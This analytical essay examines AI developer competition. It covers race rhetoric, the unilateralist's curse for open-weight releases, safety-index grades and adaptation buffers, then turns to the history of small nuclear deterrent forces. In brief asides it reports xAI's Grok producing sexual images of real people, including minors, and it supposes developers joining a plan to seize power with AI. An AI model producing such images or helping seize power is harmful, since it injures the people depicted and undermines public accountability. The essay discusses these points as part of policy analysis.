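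A leader may also prefer to cite a foreign follower as its reason for hurrying. If OpenAI said it was hurrying because of Google, the obvious remedy would be an American law binding both companies. Such a law would not bind a Chinese developer, so companies can use that developer as an argument against passing one. This gives them a motive to exaggerate the threat, though the argument may still be correct.

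In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They worry that people who believe they are competing for supremacy have less patience for safety and cooperation. Governments that hear race rhetoric from a rival may also start to compete when they otherwise would not have.

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) applies this concern to the United States and China. It argues that American claims of a race to superintelligence went further than the evidence that China was racing. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, companies and officials treated a capable follower as a determined challenger for the lead. He also warns that such claims could bring about the race they describe.

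R1 fits this account only partly. DeepSeek had come close to a leading American model within months, and its app drew millions of users, so OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons to respond. R1 was much better evidence that DeepSeek was competing for users than that it was trying to dominate the world with superintelligence.

An executive at a leading developer may sincerely fear a smaller developer and still find that fear useful when arguing against regulation. Even a leader that cites a careless smaller developer only as a pretext for weakening its own safeguards gives its closest rival a reason to do the same. The smaller developer would then have contributed to the instability without putting any real pressure on the leaders.

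### How to tell reaction from pretext

The most useful evidence of whether a smaller developer's release changed a leading developer's plans would be a dated record of those plans from before the release. We know that R1 did little to change the release date of o3-mini only because Altman had announced the timing three days before R1 came out. If leading developers gave outside evaluators their testing and release schedules in advance, the evaluators could check whether the schedules changed after a smaller developer's release, and compare any changes with those that followed a similar release by another leader.

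A real reaction should also be specific and reversible. If a small developer's model matches a leader's in biology but not in hacking, the leader has no reason to relax its cyber safeguards. If later tests show that the smaller developer's model was weaker than it seemed, as with Kimi K3, the leader should restore any safeguards it relaxed. A leader that speeds up when followers advance but never slows down when they have setbacks probably has other reasons for speeding up.

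The policies could provide some of this evidence. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it relies on comparisons with rivals, it must explain how they affected its assessment. However, each company would be reporting on its own decisions. Anthropic has committed to an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

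## Do more developers mean more chances of a dangerous release?

Even if a small developer doesn't change how the leaders behave, it can cause harm by releasing a model that criminals or terrorists can use. The developer's rank may hardly matter here, because a model from the tenth-best laboratory can still be dangerous, and if the laboratory publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The number of developers able to make such a release matters more, because it takes only one that thinks releasing is a good idea.

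Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each chose to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this as an example of a general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, although they think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

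### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose *n* developers could each release a model that would do more harm than good. They all mean well, but each must guess the release's overall value. Bostrom and colleagues write a developer's guess as the true value *V*, which is negative here, plus a random error. The developer releases the model if the error is large enough to make the guess positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*, each developer releases the model with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*).

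Each developer therefore holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one of them releases the model is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This is the unilateralist's curse. In the table, *p* is 0.05, and three simple variations show how shared judgements or rules would lower the risk.

| Developers | Independent judgements | All share one judgement half the time | Any one other developer must agree | A majority must agree |
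|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 9% | Under 0.001% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 26% | Under 0.001% |

Developers probably make similar judgements, since many use the same public tests and read the same research. That makes a harmful release less likely, but when one developer makes a mistake, the others may make it too. Shared mistakes also make majority votes less reliable. If three developers share one judgement half the time, a majority vote approves the harmful release 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent if they always judge independently.

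*p* depends on how harmful the release would be. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), *p* is 0.16, and the chance that at least one of four developers makes the release is about 50 percent. If the harm is three times as large, the chance is less than 3 percent even with 20 developers. The curse is therefore mostly a problem for releases whose danger is open to dispute.

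These figures assume that every developer is equally careful and wants what is best for the world. A company that expects to profit from a release may go ahead with less confidence that it is safe. If two developers each have a 5 percent chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 10 percent. A third developer who is just as careful raises that to 14 percent, but one with a 50 percent chance raises it to 55 percent. How careful the newcomer is therefore matters more than the increase in the number of developers, as in Polborn's model, where the most reckless competitor sets the risk for everyone.

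Developers could reduce the risk even without talking to one another, if each allowed for the possibility that it is the most optimistic. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, releases are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary as much as the errors in developers' estimates. Each of four developers should release a model only if it estimates the release's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero, rather than whenever the estimate is positive. For a release that is harmful by one standard deviation, this cuts the chance that someone goes ahead from 50 to 9 percent. A release that is beneficial by the same amount would still go ahead 94 percent of the time.

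National laws reduce this risk only partly, because a release can go ahead if any one country allows it. If ten developers work in five countries and each government has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving the release, the overall risk is 23 percent. That is lower than the 40 percent risk when all ten developers decide alone, but much higher than the risk under a common rule. A law that exempted small developers would leave each of them to decide alone.

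Voluntary restraint has sometimes worked. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. AI developers would probably find a similar pause harder, because they would be giving up customers as well as research time.

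The formula describes only harmful releases. If a release would be beneficial, having more developers makes it more likely that the public gets it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity, since mavericks often brought about what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither side's examples establish how many AI releases would be harmful. But a release of open weights cannot be undone, whereas a developer that waited too long can still publish later, which is a reason to put more weight on avoiding mistaken releases.

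### How careful are the smaller developers?

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, gives some idea of how careful different developers are. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Of the nine, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are small developers in the sense used here. The index does not cover Moonshot or MiniMax. The table shows the grades for three of the index's six subjects.

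| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D− | C− | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | C− | No | No |
| xAI | D− | D | F | Yes | No |
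| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No | No |

Many of the failing grades reflect missing documents, because the experts graded risk assessment and safety frameworks largely on what companies had published, and the smaller companies had published little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also notes that Chinese companies are subject to different national disclosure rules, so a Chinese developer without a voluntary framework may still have legal duties.

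The grades for current harms are closer to a measurement of safety because they draw on four sets of benchmark tests. Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms than Meta, despite failing on risk assessment, so their low grades elsewhere seem to be due in good part to missing documents. DeepSeek and Mistral did markedly worse than the others on the benchmarks, so their low grades reflect more than missing documents.

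This part of the index also covers privacy, military work and reported incidents, such as xAI's Grok producing sexual images of real people, including minors. A small developer with few users has fewer chances to cause a reported incident, which may raise its grade. Small size is also a poor guide to carelessness, since xAI has far more money than Z.ai and scored worse.

The leaders' safeguards are uncertain too. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the main model the experts considered. Such a trial tests whether people with the model are better able to cause serious harm than people without it. Almost none of the companies had a genuinely independent review of their safety tests.

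The British and American government tests described earlier measured how well open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could hack, which reveals little about how carefully Z.ai or Moonshot had trained them to refuse. But hacking ability may matter more than refusal training once the weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards. A small developer that carefully trained a dangerous model to refuse could therefore do as much harm by publishing it as a careless developer could. It would also need to test the model before release and, if necessary, keep the weights private.

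### How long do defenders have?

One reply to the unilateralist's curse is that the leaders usually reach a dangerous capability first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before a follower releases it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She expects AI to make some attacks much easier, but thinks trying to keep models that can help with them out of the wrong hands forever would fail.

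Her reason is that any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that stopping the spread of powerful AI depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. That chokepoint could be weak because of the unilateralist's curse, since every capable developer would have to hold back. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to prepare for harmful uses as well as try to limit what models can do.

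The buffer starts when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and ends when it is widely available. If they see it *W* months before a leader reaches it, and the first follower to make it widely available does so *L* months after the leader reaches it, the buffer lasts *W* + *L* months. Toner suggests lengthening *W* with better forecasts, including tests of how much models help people to make biological weapons, and *L* by delaying open releases. Defenders could use the time to strengthen infrastructure companies' computer security, for example, or to stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

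With no advance warning, the present lag in hacking ability gives defenders about four to seven months. That may be long enough for a large software company to repair flaws found with a leader's model, but it is probably not long enough for hospitals and power stations to replace old equipment or train the people who run it. If such work took two years, defenders would need at least 17 months' warning before the leader reached the capability.

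The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for some of them at under $50 a run. Mythos appeared in April 2026, so if open-weight developers are four to seven months behind, they would have a comparable model between August and November. Kimi K3's poor results in the government hacking tests suggest that August was too early an estimate. But publishing a fix can expose the flaw to attackers before users have received the update, as GLM-5.3's results with Firefox showed.

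Outside defenders may also have less time to prepare than the leader, which sometimes finishes a model months before releasing it. The leader could give them those extra months by warning them privately.

The buffer depends on how far behind the nearest developer that publishes its weights is. Suppose three developers are 5, 8 and 12 months behind, and all intend to publish. The buffer is five months, and it would still be five if the slowest developer closed down. If the developer five months behind kept its weights private, the buffer would lengthen to eight months. If a new developer three months behind also published, the buffer would shorten to three. A distant follower is therefore dangerous mainly when the developers ahead of it keep their weights private.

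Going faster may not help a leader lengthen the buffer. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that knowledge about AI leaks through published papers, open models and distillation, so a leader's progress also helps its competitors advance. If they are right, when a leader hurries, everyone gets the dangerous capability sooner and the leader gains little extra time for defence.

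Toner does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits the idea to misuse by people. If the danger is that developers lose control of an AI system, the leader may have the accident before any follower has a comparable model.

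### Could more developers keep power in check?

Having fewer developers would reduce the chance of a dangerous release, but it would also leave powerful AI in fewer hands. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) raises a similar concern, that helping a group to act together can be harmful if the group is already powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy the cartel by pulling out. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate.

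Applied to AI, this means that adding independent developers makes a conspiracy that needs all of them less likely, even though it makes a harmful release more likely. Suppose a plan to seize power with AI could succeed only if every leading developer took part, and each independently had a 50 percent chance of agreeing. The plan would have a 25 percent chance of going ahead with two developers, 13 percent with three and 3 percent with five.

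However, the calculation works only if one refusal can stop the plan. A small developer eight months behind the leaders might refuse without affecting the outcome. Its presence would help more if it could offer a government or the public a good enough alternative to the leaders' models, or help them defend themselves. It would also help more if the leaders all answered to the same government and the new developer did not. But a new developer could abuse its own power, particularly if it belonged to a government that wanted to control its citizens. The case for more developers on these grounds is strongest when they are independent of the leaders, close behind them, and accountable to someone.

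### Could open publication end the race?

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* offers another argument for openness. In Gan's model, laboratories race partly because getting ahead improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. If they all published their findings about capability at once, none could get ahead, so this reason to race would disappear.

Publication also makes each laboratory take account of the full danger. Suppose *N* laboratories share everything they learn, and one of them does enough extra research that it would finish a month sooner if it worked alone. Because progress now depends on the average amount of research, everyone finishes 1/*N* of a month sooner. The laboratory gets 1/*N* of the benefit of finishing a month sooner, and faces 1/*N* of the extra danger from the whole industry finishing a month sooner. The two fractions cancel, so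 the laboratory weighs benefit against danger as the industry would if it chose a common pace.

The table gives Gan's results for three laboratories. The hurdle is the reduction in danger that a laboratory requires before it accepts a month's delay. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Hurdle | Compute spent on improving models | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
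|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories keep findings private | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Findings private, but speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All publish everything at once | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Since the 75 percent is an assumption, the direction of the change is more informative than the final 6 percent.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short. First, a laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start. Under Gan's estimate of how much being early matters, a three-month head start would raise the laboratory's odds against a rival by about 25 percent. Second, laboratories may keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, foreign rivals can read what domestic laboratories publish, and Gan leaves them out of the model.

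If DeepSeek publishes a discovery while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private, the two leaders can use DeepSeek's discovery and still race each other. Publishing a model's weights may also reveal little about how its developer trained it. An extra open developer therefore brings the benefit Gan describes only if the leaders become open too.

Complete and immediate publication would also shorten the adaptation buffer. The catastrophe in Gan's model covers only loss of control of AI, so the model leaves out the harm from giving criminals or terrorists new capabilities. If everyone learned how to build a dangerous system on the day a leader did, defenders would have only the warning they already had, plus the time others needed to train the system. Sharing findings within a closed group of laboratories would preserve more of the buffer, but any member could leak them, so the chance of a leak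 would grow with the size of the group.

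## Could small nuclear forces deter great powers?

In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons between them, Britain had a small bomber force, and France had just tested its first bomb. Western strategists disagreed over whether a small force could deter a great power or would give it a reason to strike first.

### Gallois's condition

Gallois (1960), in *Apologie de l'armement nucléaire*, made the boldest case for small forces. He was a French general who had explained nuclear strategy to Charles de Gaulle in 1956, two years before de Gaulle returned to power. Gallois imagined a Denmark without allies that owned one submarine armed with nuclear missiles. An invader would gain direct access to the North Sea but would risk losing half a dozen large cities. Denmark might well surrender instead of firing, since firing would lead to its own destruction. But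 Gallois thought no invader would dare to rely on that, because it stood to lose so much more than it could gain.

His condition for deterrence can be written as

*r* × *D* > *V*

where *r* is the chance, in the attacker's eyes, that the victim retaliates, *D* is the damage the attacker would suffer, and *V* is what the conquest is worth to it. Suppose losing the cities would cost the attacker 200 and Denmark is worth 10. Any chance of retaliation above 5 percent is then enough. If the country were worth 100, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. A small state can therefore manage with a small force because it is a small prize.

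The French and British governments both reasoned this way. De Gaulle said in 1962 that France did not need to match the other side, only to make aggression not worth the risk. The Duff-Mason report, a secret British study from 1978 quoted in Hoell's *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking* (2026), observed that the Soviet Union would gain less by eliminating Britain than by eliminating the United States. It also suggested that British retaliation might deter if it left the Soviet Union unable to compete with the United States and China.

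Gallois accepted that the nuclear threat works only when a state's survival is at stake. If one country's fighters shot down another's airliner, he wrote, the second country would only protest and demand compensation, because nuclear punishment would be absurdly out of proportion.

### McNamara's objections

In his speech *The No-Cities Doctrine*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara (1962) called limited, independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He argued that using such a force against a great power's cities would be suicide, and that using it against military targets would hardly affect the war. An enemy might therefore doubt that a country with such a force would ever use it.

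He also thought a small force might be easy to destroy on the ground or in the air, and that it would invite a first strike if an enemy came to believe its owner might really use it independently. This objection is awkward for Gallois because making the threat more believable also gives the enemy a stronger reason to destroy the force.

Another reason McNamara wanted central control was that a French strike on Moscow would ruin the American plan for a nuclear war. The United States planned to attack Soviet forces but spare Soviet cities, so that the Soviet Union would have a reason to spare Western ones.

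Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, wrote in 1963 that he suspected Washington's real objection was the risk of being drawn into a nuclear war against its will. De Gaulle gave it reason to worry by calling the French force "the starter", meaning that France might use its weapons first if the Americans hesitated, and so bring them into the war. If Kissinger was right, Washington would have opposed even a force that deterred the Soviet Union.

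American policy did not follow McNamara's argument consistently. He denied that he had been talking about Britain, although a government memorandum said that his similar remarks to NATO ministers in May applied "with equal force to the British". In December 1962 President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles, partly because his officials feared that a refusal might bring down the British government. Kennedy offered France the missiles on the same terms, but de Gaulle refused. France had neither the submarines nor the warheads for them, and he did not believe he could withdraw French weapons from a joint force during a nuclear crisis.

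### What would be left after a first strike

Gallois's inequality leaves out the possibility that the attacker destroys the small force before it can fire. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, RAND Corporation analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) had already attacked the belief that nuclear weapons deter automatically, and named Gallois among those who held it. Wohlstetter was mainly worried that a surprise attack might catch American bombers at their bases. His point applies more strongly to a country with only a few bombers.

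Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate. In Wohlstetter's account, a force must survive, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its targets. A weapon with an 80 percent chance of completing each of these five steps has only a 33 percent chance of completing them all.

With *s* as the chance that the force survives, the condition becomes

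*s* × *r* × *D* > *V*

where *r* is now the chance that the government retaliates if it still can. The table uses invented numbers and treats the force as either surviving whole or not at all.

| Small force | *s* | *r* | *D* | *V* | Expected damage | Attack deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine at sea | 95% | 20% | 200 | 10 | 38 | Yes |
| Bombers at a few known bases | 10% | 20% | 200 | 10 | 4 | No |
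| Submarine, but the government would almost certainly not fire | 95% | 2% | 200 | 10 | 3.8 | No |
| Submarine defending a richer prize | 95% | 20% | 200 | 50 | 38 | No |

Gallois had seen the danger that an attacker could destroy a small nuclear force before it was used. In his example, he gave Denmark a submarine because it would survive such an attack, and he thought that burying missiles or keeping them moving would also protect them. He and Wohlstetter therefore disagreed less about what deterrence requires than about how hard it is to achieve.

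British experience suggests that a small nuclear force could deter a great power, but that this was harder than Gallois implied. Soviet air defences made Britain's bombers less likely to get through, and Britain abandoned a land-based missile, Blue Streak, in 1960, partly because it was vulnerable. Submarines solved that problem, but in 1975 British military and intelligence chiefs judged that Polaris was no longer fully effective against the missile defences around Moscow. The Chevaline upgrade took 15 years and cost £1 billion. The Duff-Mason report found that Britain needed four submarines to be sure of keeping one at sea, and five to keep two there. The government settled for four to save money.

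It was also hard to say how much damage was enough. A policy like Britain's is usually called minimum deterrence, which means keeping only enough weapons to do unacceptable damage to an attacker's cities. The introduction to *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1959 reprint of Wohlstetter's paper, unsympathetically described minimum deterrence as a theory that Soviet superiority didn't matter as long as America could still devastate Soviet cities.

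British planners first aimed at 40 cities, then 20, then 15 by 1962, and later seven to ten. De Gaulle wanted to threaten between 20 and 40. McNamara's standard for American forces was being able to destroy about half of Soviet industry and kill a quarter of the population. These figures partly reflect what each country could afford, and none shows what would have deterred Soviet leaders.

### Several centres of decision

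The French general André Beaufre offered a more modest defence of small forces. In *Dissuasion et stratégie* (1964), he argued that an alliance with several centres of decision is harder to attack because the attacker has to predict what more than one government will do. According to Hoell, Beaufre thought the French force was credible only as part of a wider Western front. The book drew some interest in the Eastern bloc, where Zvada's *Odstrašování a strategie* (1967) reviewed it in several instalments for Czechoslovak officers.

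Suppose Soviet leaders thought there was a 90 percent chance that the United States would retaliate for an attack on Western Europe, and a 20 percent chance each for Britain and France. If the three decided independently, the chance that at least one would retaliate was 94 percent, so the smaller forces added little. If the chance of American retaliation was only 10 percent, the British and French forces raised the chance of any retaliation from 10 to 42 percent. British or French retaliation would have done much less damage than an American attack, but by Gallois's reasoning, less damage might have been enough to deter the Soviet Union.

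Extra centres of decision also make it more likely that at least one government will launch by accident or misjudgement, as with the unilateralist's curse. The strategist Herman Kahn worried in 1961 that small nuclear powers would bring more accidents, more blackmail and more pressure to strike first. Discussing the United States, Russia and China, Payne (2022) argues in *Multilateral Deterrence* that every new nuclear power multiplies the unknowns on which deterrence depends. Beaufre saw uncertainty as a reason for an attacker to hold back, but it could also lead the attacker to miscalculate.

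NATO eventually sided with Beaufre. In the Ottawa Declaration of June 1974, its members described the British and French forces as "capable of playing a deterrent role of their own" and as strengthening the alliance's overall deterrence. This was a political statement, and it came after President Nixon's government had begun to help the French programme. But the forces had also changed since McNamara's speech. Britain now had its Polaris submarines, and France put its third missile submarine into service in 1974. These changes greatly weakened his objection that small forces were easy to destroy, but not his doubt that anyone would dare to use them.

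The enemy must also believe that the smaller governments would decide for themselves, because otherwise a second centre of decision adds nothing to its calculations. Some Russian strategists have dismissed the British force as an extension of the American one, while others have more recently concluded that they may have underestimated it.

### Which postures deterred?

Vipin Narang's *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014) identifies three postures in how China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa planned to use their nuclear weapons. A catalytic posture means hinting at using or revealing the weapons to get a powerful friend to step in. Assured retaliation means keeping a force that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back. Asymmetric escalation means preparing to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion.

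Narang finds that only asymmetric escalation, the posture of France and later Pakistan, reliably deterred conventional attacks. Israel had a catalytic posture in 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked it. India relied on assured retaliation and could not prevent Pakistan from sending troops across the line of control in Kashmir in 1999. India fought to expel them but kept its own forces on its side of the line, and Narang attributes much of this restraint to Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons early.

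These results count against the simplest version of Gallois's argument. A submarine may deter a nuclear attack, but a conventional invader can doubt that its victim would start a nuclear war, so *r* may be very low. The British government thought that a force with only short-range weapons would also fail, because a stronger enemy could threaten to escalate beyond anything Britain could match. A force with only one submarine at sea could reveal the submarine's position by firing a missile as a warning. At the end of the 1980s Britain still had shorter-range weapons that it could use for signalling.

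Narang's evidence for asymmetric escalation comes from only two countries, France and Pakistan. It rests heavily on Pakistan, because France also had American protection for most of the period. The posture is also risky, because weapons ready for early use are more exposed to accidents and to officers who might fire them without permission.

### The dangerous interval

A small nuclear power is most exposed when it has done enough to alarm an enemy but cannot yet survive an attack. Britain took about sixteen years to get from its first test in 1952 to its first operational Polaris submarine. France took eleven years to get from its first test in 1960 to its first operational missile submarine in 1971. American protection helped both countries through this period.

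An enemy can have a reason to attack a small state's nuclear force before it becomes secure. Suppose the enemy expects to lose 30 units of influence and security once the force is secure. Today the force has a 10 percent chance of surviving an attack, and if it survived, there is a 50 percent chance its owner would fire whatever was left. If retaliation would do 200 units of damage, the enemy's expected loss from it is 10. If the enemy would lose another 15 in the rest of the war, its total expected loss from attacking now is 25, which is less than 30. Once the force has a 95 percent chance of surviving, the expected loss from retaliation rises to 95 and the attack no longer makes sense. The owner may also be tempted to fire early in a crisis, because it could lose its weapons if it waits.

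An enemy can attack a nuclear programme most safely before the first bomb exists. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compares pairs of states year by year from 1941 to 2000, using cases in which one attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider an attack when the two had fought before, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged widely. This fits the American treatment of France. Washington disliked the French programme, but it withheld missiles and technical information rather than attacking.

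China's nuclear programme shows how far two great powers went in considering an attack on it, and why they might have held back. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) describe how Kennedy's officials studied air strikes, sabotage and commando raids by Taiwanese forces. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's facilities or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Some American officials doubted that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power much, and an attack might have missed facilities they did not know about. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb the next month.

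China was still at risk of attack after its first nuclear test. In August 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, but it had few means of delivering one and no force that was sure to survive an attack. The Soviet Union did not attack, but this is weak evidence that China's small force deterred it. The Soviet Union may have feared that some Chinese weapons would survive, but it also risked a long conventional war with an enormous country.

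Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq was years from a weapon and could not respond in kind, but it then pursued enriched uranium in secret. An attack during the dangerous period before a state has a weapon can therefore prolong that period.

### Influence without a bomb

Some states develop the ability to build a nuclear weapon soon but stop short of building one. This ability, called latency, usually depends on plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Japan has both kinds of technology but no weapons programme. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann argues that latency can deter in three ways. A state can threaten to build a bomb if provoked, it can threaten to build one and use it later, or its rivals may suspect that it already has one.

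The delay is a weakness, because a bomb that takes six months to build may come too late if an invader can win in three weeks. The state might also lose trade and allies by building one, so rivals may not believe that it would do so over a minor dispute. According to Fuhrmann, latency works best when the stakes are high enough to make the threat believable and the state otherwise shows restraint. Rivals must expect it to build the bomb if they attack and to refrain if they don't. If the state seems to be working towards a bomb anyway, rivals have little reason to wait, and Fuhrmann finds that latency can then provoke conflict and arms races.

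Iran had enriched uranium to close to weapons grade by June 2025, but this did not deter Israel and the United States from bombing its nuclear facilities that month. However, Iran also had all three characteristics that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with attacks, so it is hard to say how much a more restrained programme would have protected it.

### Britain and France without American protection

The old dispute has revived because European governments are less sure that the United States would defend them. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France agreed that there was "no extreme threat to Europe" to which they would not respond, but they did not say that the response would be nuclear. President Macron went further in a speech on 2 March 2026, setting out what he called *dissuasion avancée*, or forward deterrence. Forward deterrence involves consultations with Britain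 and seven other countries, among them Germany, Poland and Denmark (Fayet, 2026, *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*).

Gallois's hypothetical Denmark had its own submarine, whereas the real Denmark would depend on a French president's willingness to risk Paris for Copenhagen. The French Ministry of Defence still describes deterrence much as Gallois did, as a threat of damage out of all proportion to anything an aggressor could gain. But extending that threat to protect other countries makes the condition for deterrence harder to meet. An attacker may think France less likely to retaliate for another country, which lowers *r*, and several countries together are worth more to an attacker, which raises *V*. France has also said that it will not share the decision to fire.

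Hoell argues that losing American protection would weaken one of the main advantages of having several nuclear powers in an alliance. While the United States backs Britain and France, an enemy that destroyed either country's force would still face the much larger American one. Without that backing, two small arsenals in two fairly small countries become tempting targets. Submarines make them much harder to destroy, and modern missiles are more accurate than those of the Cold War. But neither country has ever had to deter a nuclear superpower without American backing, so we cannot tell from their record whether Gallois or McNamara was right.

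## Did small nuclear forces speed up the superpower arms race?

A small nuclear force may lead the great powers to build more weapons whether or not it deters anyone. China is the strongest example. On 18 September 1967, Robert McNamara announced that the United States would build a missile defence, soon named Sentinel, to protect its cities from Chinese attack. China had tested its first bomb only three years earlier and had no missile that could reach America.

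The announcement surprised people because it followed a long argument against missile defence. McNamara said that if the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system against the Soviet Union, Moscow would be "strongly motivated to so increase their offensive capability" that the system would gain America nothing (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He thought a light system against China might be worth having. Pentagon sources expected China to have 10 to 50 rudimentary intercontinental missiles by the mid-1970s (Gwertzman, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls*, 1967). The light system would cost about $5 billion and a heavy one $40 billion.

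### Why a shield against China could worry Moscow

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, estimated how many Americans a light defence would save. Its estimates for a Soviet attack assume that Moscow would not respond to the defence by building more missiles.

| Attack on the United States | Deaths without the defence | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|
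| China strikes with 25 missiles | 5 million | 0 |
| China strikes with 75 missiles | 10 million | 1 million |
| Soviet Union strikes first | 100 million | 85 million |
| Soviet Union retaliates after an American first strike | 80 million | 65 million |

The defence would have had 480 long-range and 455 short-range interceptors, while American intelligence projected 1,083 to 1,608 warheads on Soviet missiles by 1976. So it could not have protected the country from a full Soviet attack. But a government that fears a first strike counts only the weapons it would have left afterwards. If an American attack destroyed 90 percent of 1,200 Soviet warheads, a defence able to stop 75 warheads would block more than 60 percent of the remaining 120, compared with only 6 percent of the original force.

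A light defence could also be expanded into a larger one. McNamara's plan included five long-range radars, and a $9.9 billion plan to defend 25 cities against the Soviet Union needed only six, although it also needed 1,200 long-range interceptors and many more of the smaller radars. If Moscow had done nothing to counter it, the larger system would have cut American deaths from Soviet retaliation from 80 million to 15 million. According to *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000), the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said in 1969 that even a light system might eventually make a first strike easier.

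Semenov had some reason to worry. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019) recounts that two senior Pentagon officials, Paul Nitze and John Foster, wanted to keep the option of a large system, and that eight of the first ten areas the army chose to survey were near major cities. Senator J. William Fulbright predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long". McNamara himself warned in his speech of pressure to expand it.

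McNamara calculated that 200 more mobile missiles would let the Soviet Union restore most of the damage that the 25-city system prevented, raising American deaths from Soviet retaliation to 75 million. If Soviet leaders thought that being able to kill 22 million Americans was enough to deter an attack, they would have to spend only $1 for every $4 that America spent on defence. If they wanted to be able to kill 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67 for every $1 that America spent.

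### What Sentinel led to

This mechanism is convincing, but there is little evidence that Sentinel caused much of the build-up that followed. McNamara's 1966 memorandum already projected 6,931 warheads on American missiles by 1976. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) counted 1,656 missile launchers on land and in submarines. The number of missiles planned for 1976 was almost the same, so most of the growth in warheads would come from fitting several to each missile.

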